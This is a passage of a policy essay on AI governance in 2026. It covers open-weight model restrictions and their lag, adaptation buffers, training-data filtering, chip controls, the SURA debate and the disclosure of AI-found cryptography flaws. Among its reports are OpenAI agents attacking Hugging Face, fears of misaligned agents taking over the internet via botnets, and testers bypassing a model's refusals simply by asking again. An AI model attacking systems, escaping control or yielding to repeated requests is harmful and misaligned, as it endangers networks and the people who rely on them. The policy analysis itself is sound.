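The Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals, citing national security, but the companies were more careful in public. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he did not support a ban. OpenAI told the Times that both open and closed models have a role, and that Chinese progress was a reason for a national framework. Anthropic declined to comment to the Times but said elsewhere that it had never advocated a ban on open weights.

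Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that the two companies would persuade the White House and lock in their market position. They argued that open models speed up innovation and help defenders. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the case publicly, and an alliance that Nvidia had started for open security tools grew to more than 230 members. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition".

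Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, thought the dispute was mostly about money and market power. He was probably right about both sides, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run an open model. But their financial interests don't by themselves make their arguments unsound.

A bigger problem is that the proposed restrictions would mostly have bound people who weren't planning to attack anyone. If an American bank can't use K3, it is safer from backdoors and Moonshot may lose income, but a criminal can still download the weights. A ban on hosting would have caused criminals some trouble, because few of them own enough hardware to run K3. At half a byte for each of its 2.8 trillion parameters, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes, about the memory of 18 Nvidia H100 chips. But criminals could rent that much hardware outside the United States.

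Other proposals rely on testing. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests requiring every model, American or Chinese, to pass tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control before anyone may sell it in the United States. This would be fairer than a ban on Chinese models and would produce useful evidence, but it wouldn't stop downloads either.

The administration backed off and turned to making American open models more competitive. Its August framework explicitly leaves released open models unrestricted, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

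Anyone who worries mainly about misuse will find this policy backward, because it places the closest scrutiny on models that a company can still switch off. It makes more sense to someone who fears concentrated power. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, also thinks open models protect people. His company used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Henry Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, considers that argument overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

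### When is intervention extraordinary?

The journalist Derek Thompson argued that AI's dangers justify "extraordinary regulations" that keep companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous. He accepts much of what Kapoor and Narayanan say about jobs, but he thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because dangerous abilities emerge that even its developers didn't expect, so past experience is a poor guide to them.

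In their Knight First Amendment Institute reply, written before the June order, Kapoor and Narayanan list three marks of an extraordinary intervention. It is precautionary, restricting people because of harm that is expected but not yet demonstrated. It burdens those who aren't directly responsible, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse. And it bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration. The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger its justification should be.

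The June recall had all three marks. Anthropic knew of no harm from the bypass, the burden fell on the company and its customers, and officials acted through a letter they didn't publish. The early-access order was much milder, at least as written. A ban on open models would have had the first two marks, and also the third unless Congress passed it. Thompson could therefore avoid one of their objections by asking for a statute, as Anthropic does.

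Kapoor and Narayanan also worry that to keep a capability scarce, a government would have to restrict open weights, then paid access to capable closed models, and perhaps the movement of researchers between countries. They want people like Thompson to say where they would stop. They recall that after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to publish bomb-making instructions online. Congress eventually passed a much narrower version. The government also treated encryption software as a weapon for export purposes. Courts and later administrations undid most of those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

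These cases show that governments can overreact, but encryption never threatened to kill millions of people. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves mention dynamite, whose wide use by terrorists helped lead to the FBI's surveillance powers. Society accepted that expansion, so the historical record is mixed.

Their most awkward admission is that governments have neglected resilience, which they blame on the procedures and veto points the federal government has accumulated. This weakens their case because they partly compare restrictions as governments actually impose them with resilience as it could be. If a restriction reliably delayed attackers by three months, and a good hardening program would gain six months but might never happen, the program would be the better choice only if its chance of success was above one half. The government's record doesn't justify that much confidence.

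But restrictions depend on the same government, whose conduct in June was unimpressive. They can also fail all at once if a single foreign laboratory publishes an equally capable model. If the restriction has only an even chance of holding, its expected delay falls to a month and a half, and the program needs just a one in four chance of success to match it. Even if the program reaches only a third of hospitals, those hospitals are safer.

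The admission therefore makes it harder to rely on resilience alone in the next year or two, but it doesn't make restrictions last any longer. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that governments which don't invest in resilience will be forced into more burdensome and less effective measures. Thompson may be right about what governments will do for this very reason.

### How far behind are the open models?

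Restrictions on closed models can keep a capability from attackers only until an open model matches it. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. It compared models on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it measured the lag by counting back to the last date when the leading closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open model.

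The estimated lag depends on what "clearly better" means. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times using random samples of the benchmark results. It used a lenient test, counting the open model as having caught up if it won in at least 5% of those trials. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's main score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, using METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For closed models, that length doubles about every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can.

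Mozilla also finds that open models double their task length every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This projection is uncertain because Mozilla describes the calculation as simplified, and Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag was slightly larger in 2026 than in the years before.

| Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | An index of many benchmarks | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
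| Mozilla, September | Length of tasks completed half the time | 4.4 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 |
| AISI, July | Hacking skills and simulated attacks | 4–7 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2's overall ability | About 6 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2's hacking ability | About 4 |
| Epoch AI, October | An index of hacking benchmarks | 6–7 |

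(CAISI is the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.)

The difference between public and private benchmarks suggests that developers of open models tune them more heavily to tests they can see. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed models tend to be more reliable than open ones with similar scores, in ways benchmarks don't capture. Open models therefore probably lag by more than four months in everyday work.

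Closed models' lead over open ones is even longer when unreleased models are counted. Epoch AI can include only models with enough public results, and closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best ones, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. However, a hospital that doesn't know about this extra lead gains nothing from it.

The hacking results matter most for misuse. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI reports that two recent open models lag by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The lower figure is for separate hacking skills and the higher one is for whole attacks on simulated networks. AISI cautions that these figures don't predict how soon open models will match the large jumps that closed models made in April.

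The lag in ability also doesn't measure differences in price or safeguards. The open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task on tasks that both models solved every time, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore try about 45 times as many of these tasks with DeepSeek's model. The model sometimes refused, but AISI's testers could usually get it to comply just by asking again.

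### How much a few months are worth

Helen Toner, a researcher at CSET and former OpenAI board member, suggested in 2025 that defenders should treat this lag as an adaptation buffer. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she distinguishes two things a government might try to control. One is the frontier, meaning whatever models are most capable at the time. These always require a lot of money and computing power, so they are fairly easy to find. The other is a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack the power grid. A fixed capability gets cheaper every year, and often goes from needing a world-class data center to needing only a good gaming computer in about two years.

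Stopping terrorists from using dangerous AI requires controlling access to a fixed set of capabilities. Toner compares this to controlling uranium in a world where the amount needed for a bomb keeps shrinking, until inspectors would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. She was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous AI from malicious actors by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Toner thinks such measures can help only for a while.

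Toner thinks the danger remains, so she doesn't accept that this settles the matter in favor of open models. She proposes using the buffer for large, urgent projects, such as helping utilities redesign their security and stockpiling protective equipment for pandemics. Governments can also lengthen the buffer by delaying wide access a little or by predicting dangerous capabilities earlier. When OpenAI reported in 2025 that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, Toner thought the buffer for that ability had already begun.

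The arithmetic is simple. The time a sector spends exposed is

time it needs to prepare − advance warning − time until open models catch up

or zero if the result is negative. If open models match a dangerous capability after 4 months and hospitals need 12 months to prepare, they are exposed for 8.

| Change | Warning | Open models catch up | Hospitals need | Exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
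| Open release two weeks later | 0 | 4.5 | 12 | 7.5 |
| Defenders start a month early | 1 | 4 | 12 | 7 |
| Open release two months later | 0 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Hospitals prepare twice as fast | 0 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Two-month delay and faster preparation | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The third row shows roughly the most the June order could achieve, if officials used the 30 days to help hospitals as well as test the model. For a single capability, a month of restriction has the same effect as a month of faster preparation. But each new capability needs a new restriction, while a hospital that has learned to install updates quickly will probably be faster next time too.

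A restriction delays the spread of a capability only until a laboratory it doesn't cover matches that capability. If one laboratory would match it after four months and another after five, delaying the first by a year gains only one month. American rules have this problem because the leading open models are Chinese. Restrictions can also take useful tools away from defenders. If a restriction delays attackers by two months but slows hospitals by three, the hospitals are exposed for nine months instead of eight.

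Measured patching times show that nearly all the preparation time goes to testing and installing fixes. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to fix on average, though that figure is probably too low because it leaves out the thousands still waiting. If writing a fix takes two weeks of a hospital's 12 months of preparation, writing it instantly would shorten the exposure only from 8 months to 7.5.

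The same two weeks are plenty of time for a browser that updates itself. Mozilla also fixes bugs much faster than it used to. It fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. At the old pace of 30 a month, about 300 of those 423 bugs would still have been open after four months. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the change partly to better models and partly to better ways of steering them and filtering out their false alarms.

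Fast repairs also create a danger, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, so they don't need a model good enough to find it. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarized an experiment in which GLM-5.3, an open model, turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

That changes the calculation for a hospital that installs repairs slowly. If a software maker publishes a repair after two weeks and the hospital installs it after 12 months, the hospital is exposed for 11.5 months, not 8. The lag between open and closed models hardly matters in this case, so delaying the next open model would help the hospital far less than installing repairs faster.

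Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short if a new technique suddenly makes models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, or if several threats arrive at once. She also excludes AI takeover from the argument, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of adapting to machines smarter than themselves. That puts her between Narayanan and Kapoor, who trust adaptation more widely, and MIRI, which doesn't trust it at all against superintelligence.

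### Removing the dangerous material

A developer can also try to make a model less dangerous before publishing its weights (the second row of the table). In August, the Chinese company Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Epoch AI later used the same model against Firefox.

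Moonshot tried something more ambitious by removing cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on October 23 and whose weights it published on November 4. The Next Web reported that the removal cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal eliminated about a sixth of the gain the new model would otherwise have made.

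K3.1 Pro fails 19% of the test, about twice the 9.5% that an unfiltered version fails, but it is still far better at hacking than its predecessor. The comparison with the predecessor matters more for marginal risk, because attackers already had that model. Much of K3.1 Pro's remaining hacking ability probably comes from general programming skill, which Moonshot can't remove without ruining the product.

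Refusal training is easy to undo because the knowledge is still in the model. Removing dangerous material from the training data might avoid that problem. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch without text related to biological threats. The models still resisted learning that material after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of it. They did about as well on unrelated subjects as models trained on unfiltered data.

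That is encouraging, but the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so an attacker could restore some of the ability by giving such a model a search tool. The models were also far smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which may learn missing material faster.

The result may not carry over to hacking either. A model can program very well without the knowledge needed to grow a virus, but finding a security flaw depends largely on understanding code. Removal therefore looks more promising for biology, where defenses are slow to build and a single failure could be catastrophic. For hacking, Moonshot's own figures suggest a short delay at best.

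### Fewer chips, slower releases

The US government can also slow Chinese open models by making them harder to train. Export controls had already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese laboratories could rent the same chips in data centers abroad. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a license for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it can no longer rent any of these chips abroad.

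This could lengthen the buffer considerably. Suppose Moonshot now releases a major model every six months, and each is one month behind the closed frontier when it comes out. An open model would then match a new closed capability after one to seven months, depending on when in the release cycle the capability appears, or after four months on average. With a year between releases, the delay would be one to 13 months, or seven on average. Hospitals that need 12 months to prepare would be exposed for about five months instead of eight.

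The gain would be much smaller if Alibaba, Z.ai or DeepSeek released a comparable model in between, so the rule has to slow all of them. The gain also depends on how many licenses the government grants. Kapoor and Narayanan consider chip controls a fairly modest intervention, but doubt that they do much to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

Toner's distinction explains why the rule might work and why its effect should fade. Training the first open model to match a new capability usually takes a large data center, which a government can find and license. Training later ones takes much less computing power, and nobody has to train anything to use a model that is already public.

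## November–December 2026: Should one careful company take the lead?

A lead of a few months can give hospitals time to repair their software. It might also give the leading company time to make its next model safe. Scott Alexander defended this second use in "Against SURA", a post from autumn 2026 that started an argument among people who mostly agree that superintelligence could kill everyone.

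SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes Alexander's definition. Under SURA, a company that takes misalignment seriously must stop even if its rivals won't. Its employees should quit, including those who work on alignment and those who think their company is better than the others. A country that shares the concern should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if China continues. Alexander objects that SURA comes "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

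His first choice, Plan A, is a pause that everyone agrees to, including governments. Plan C is the fallback if that fails, and accounts of it differ. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, breaks it into four steps. First, companies that take alignment seriously widen their lead. Second, when AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause. Third, they put all their effort into making one AI safe. Fourth, they release it just before less careful companies catch up.

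EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) describes a harsher version, in which the leader also halts its rivals' development worldwide. Alexander's reply to Buterin, quoted in part in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), fits the milder version better. Alexander writes that his second choice is for the most safety-minded companies to work out a pause among themselves.

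### Should worried workers quit?

As Mowshowitz summarizes the argument, Alexander thinks a global pause probably won't happen, so a large share of good futures depend on Plan C. Plan C needs companies full of people who worry about alignment, and SURA tells those people to leave. Alexander also thinks SURA would hurt the chances of a global pause.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a global pause has a 10% chance of happening and would give people a 95% chance of survival, while Plan C would give them 60%. Their overall chance is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.6, or about 64%. If SURA raises the chance of a pause to 15% but cuts Plan C's chance of success by a sixth, to 50%, the overall chance falls to about 57%. But if Plan C had only a 10% chance to begin with, the same campaign would raise the overall chance from 18.5% to about 21%. With these numbers, SURA helps only if Plan C's chance is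 below about 25%, so much of the dispute depends on how hard alignment would be during a race.

The sum leaves out the possibility that superintelligence isn't coming soon. A reader of Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, asked what the downside of his preparations would be if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Under Plan C, one company would have a huge lead without superintelligence to justify it.

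Mowshowitz, who wants development to stop, agrees that Plan A may well fail and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he doubts that there is much of a trade-off. He expects, though he isn't certain, that reasonable versions of SURA would help even Plan C. If he is right, SURA has no downside in the example above. He also thinks that the world should prepare for both plans, but that any one person or group can work on just one. His basic objection is that someone who is helping to build a thing that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

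The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander picked a weak version of unilateral stopping to argue against. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that one company stop its frontier training on its own terms, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody follows. A three-month trial would shorten the company's lead by about three months. Irving doubts that it would be easier to have each company promise to pause if the others do, because the companies would have to act on ambiguous evidence about one another, which companies rarely do. His own version has a weakness too, since rivals who know that the pause will end if they ignore it can wait for that to happen.

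Alexander compares unilateral stopping to surrender. In the reply that Pace quotes, he says war is evil, but he wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army or want a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace offers a different comparison, in which drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government and a citizens' militia plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. If the government managed to stop the cartels, it would hardly reward the militia.

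Ukraine's weapons won't attack Ukraine on their own, but an AI might attack its makers if they can't control it. Alexander's comparison therefore works only if the careful company is much less likely than its rivals to lose control of its AI, while Pace's works only if the difference is small.

### Buterin's objections

Buterin's first objection to Plan C draws on an idea from Alexander, whom he has counted among his heroes since he was a teenager. In an essay from the 2010s, Alexander distinguished methods that work better for people who are right, such as logical debate, from methods that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Buterin puts Plan C in the second group because any company or country can decide that it is the good one and should therefore get ahead, and in most serious conflicts both sides have decent reasons to think so. He finds Alexander's tone much wiser than that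 of Americans who openly want to dominate AI, but thinks their plans are basically the same.

Alexander answered that he wants a bargain first, but that the better side doesn't have to surrender if bargaining fails. That is a fair reply to the charge that he prefers force to persuasion. But under Plan C the careful companies have to build their lead before anyone knows whether bargaining has failed, and the race may make a bargain harder to reach.

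Buterin's next objection is that Plan C depends on assumptions that may be false. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) lists three: that people can align a very powerful system, that they can work on its safety separately from its capabilities, and that the leader can stay in control during a high-pressure race. The second assumption matters because a company that can improve safety only by also improving capability would keep moving toward danger during its own pause.

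He also expects that companies that follow Plan C will come to distrust one another. Each would see faster development or weaker safeguards at another company as a threat, even if all of them said they were protecting the public. Pressure to stay ahead would encourage them to be secretive and to trust fewer and fewer people.

Suppose companies A and B both take alignment seriously. B is one month behind A, and the nearest careless company is six months behind A. If A and B pause together, they have up to six months for safety work. If A can't trust B to stop, A has only one month. B has a similar reason to doubt A, and secrecy prevents either from checking. Because the careless company is also secretive, A may know only that it is between three and nine months behind, in which case A can safely count on just three. Alexander accepts that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause.

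Buterin also complains about who gets a say. He thinks AI circles around San Francisco have shifted from trying to build large coalitions to trusting small ones. If a few executives and officials control the most powerful AI, everyone else depends on their goodwill. He points out that the leading companies' plans for sharing the wealth focus on their own countries and include no enforceable arrangement for the rest of the world. A company could address part of this complaint with binding contracts, but foreign countries would still have little power to enforce them against the owner of a superintelligence.

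This is partly why he sympathizes with open-weight laboratories in China and elsewhere. He has a hard time taking seriously the label "distillation attackers", used in accusations like the one against Moonshot. He thinks open models reduce closed companies' advantage and give more people access to defensive tools.

### What he would do instead

Buterin still wants widely shared defenses, cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight. He also suggests a "transparent sandbox", in which several jurisdictions would each physically hold part of a model's weights, so that none could run the model alone, provided nobody kept a complete copy. That would make it harder for one company to take sole control, but it wouldn't stop a misaligned AI from deceiving all the jurisdictions.

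Nobody can split a model's weights this way and also publish them. Buterin probably intends the sandbox for people who fear superintelligence and open models more than he does, since he ends his essay by asking how he would approach AI safety if he shared those fears.

His position on slowing AI has changed in emphasis since January 2025, when he proposed liability and an emergency switch for AI hardware and rejected a plan for a decisive American lead. He now makes much the same objection to a lead held by well-meaning companies. The sandbox doesn't replace the switch, because it would govern who controls a finished model and wouldn't slow the training of the next one. He advises workers to follow SURA, move to work that is entirely for social benefit, or leave the field quietly.

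Both men care so much about a lead because of a danger Buterin described in his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. He said that if progress came in a sudden leap, whoever made it could find all the other improvements first and take over everything. Alexander sees this as a reason to want a careful company in front, while Buterin sees it as a reason to keep anyone from getting that far ahead.

### Amodei's case for pacing

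Anthropic is probably the company that best fits Plan C, but Dario Amodei describes its strategy differently. He writes in his November essay that his "Race to the Top" means showing that careful practices are possible and making rivals copy them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He concedes that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

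By September, Amodei (2026) had concluded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that good practices weren't enough, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

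He therefore wants companies to improve their models more slowly, without halting training. His plan has three steps:

- Each company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

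Anthropic has already begun the first step. That step could also reduce the distrust Buterin expects, because evaluators inside A and B could check whether each had paused.

In November Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He still calls stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build it first, its benefits are large, and he believes people can build it safely. He therefore disagrees with Alexander, whose first choice is a global pause, as well as with Mowshowitz.

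Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but objects to letting the leading company set the pace for everyone. Amodei's later call for legislation partly answers this objection. It won't satisfy Raemon (2026), in *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)*, who thinks Anthropic steers governments toward rules that are far too weak. Raemon also has the impression that OpenAI would be less keen on recursive self-improvement if Anthropic were less keen on it.

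The lead may also be too short. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk, but MIRI puts the American lead over China at around six months. Neither stopping nor slowing down can delay the frontier by more than the length of the lead. If American companies worked at half speed and Chinese ones kept up America's old pace, the Chinese companies would draw level after a year. By then the Americans would have made six months' worth of progress, so the slowdown would have gained six months.

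The delay could be longer if Chinese companies depend on copying American models, because slower American progress would then slow them too. Chip controls might also extend it. Otherwise, an extra year requires an agreement with China, which is the part of Amodei's plan he is least sure anyone can achieve.

### A secret about the internet's cryptography

In December the leading companies had to decide what to do with dangerous knowledge that few others had. On December 2, three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said that American companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the three bodies reported no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA, in a separate notice that day, called the discoveries a "significant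 threat".

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so users have to replace the algorithms rather than install an ordinary software update. The companies say that the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, are unaffected and that the public faces no immediate threat. They told the government first and consulted it on what to disclose. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods. They haven't named the algorithms either.

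Buterin asked the companies to publish the weaknesses, or at least to name the affected algorithms. He has a practical interest because Ethereum's signatures, like Bitcoin's, depend on elliptic curves, and the companies haven't said whether elliptic curves are affected. Nobody can order a decentralized network to upgrade, so its users have to be persuaded, and it is hard to persuade them without knowing what is wrong.

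The table shows what each standard recommends. Entries marked "implied" are inferences.

| Standard | Name the algorithms now? | Publish the methods now? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt (MIRI) | Only if it helps defenders more than attackers (implied) | No (implied) | The main remedy is to stop building models that can do this (implied) |
| A careful leader (Anthropic and OpenAI) | No | No | Defenders need time to switch |
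| Defensive acceleration (Buterin) | Yes | Yes, if possible | People should be able to protect themselves without relying on a few insiders (implied) |
| Open development | Yes (implied) | Yes, perhaps after a short delay (implied) | Outsiders can check the findings and the replacements (implied) |
| Normal technology | Yes, after a short warning period (implied) | Later (implied) | Institutions need to know what to replace first (implied) |
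| Alignment optimists | No clear answer (implied) | No clear answer (implied) | Easy alignment doesn't settle questions of misuse (implied) |

The case for a careful leader looks fairly strong here. Two companies found something dangerous and warned the government before releasing the models. Even Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, warned that some new AI capabilities could have terrifying consequences if closed American models didn't have a large lead. The two rivals also cooperated, though this was much easier than agreeing to pause, because neither had to give up a product.

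The episode doesn't show that either company could align a superintelligence, and it suggests that such a lead may be short. The companies may not have found the same weaknesses, but both found some within a few months, and they acknowledge that American laboratories aren't the only ones. They plan to finish replacing their cryptography in the first half of 2027, up to seven months after the announcement. AISI estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. If a similar lag applied to breaking cryptography, open models might find the weaknesses at about the time the companies finished protecting themselves, and most hospitals would take longer to do the same.

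Secrecy also gives an advantage to the people who know about the weakness. The NSA protects American networks but also spies on foreign ones, so it could use a weakness that other governments can't identify. Outsiders have had some chance to check the claims. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery was new and valid after a briefing from the United States. But a hospital in India or Brazil still has to take this on trust.

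Publishing the methods would help attackers most, so the harder choice is whether to name the algorithms. Suppose a hospital has 20 systems, needs a month to replace the cryptography in each, and uses the weak algorithm in only four. If it knows which algorithm is weak, it can fix those four in four months. If it doesn't, it has to work through the systems in random order, and will take about 17 months on average to fix the last of the four. But the name also helps attackers. If there are five plausible algorithms and a strong model takes a month to examine each, the name cuts the average search from three months to one. The hospital is therefore exposed for about three months if the algorithm is named and 14 months if it isn't.

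If all 20 systems use the weak algorithm, knowing its name doesn't help the hospital set priorities. The hospital is exposed for 19 months if the algorithm is named and 17 if it isn't. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, so the weaknesses probably don't affect everything. Buterin's request for the names is therefore fairly reasonable, though only people who know the details can do this calculation with real numbers. If the companies committed to naming the algorithms once they had secured their own systems, hospitals would get the list by the middle of 2027.
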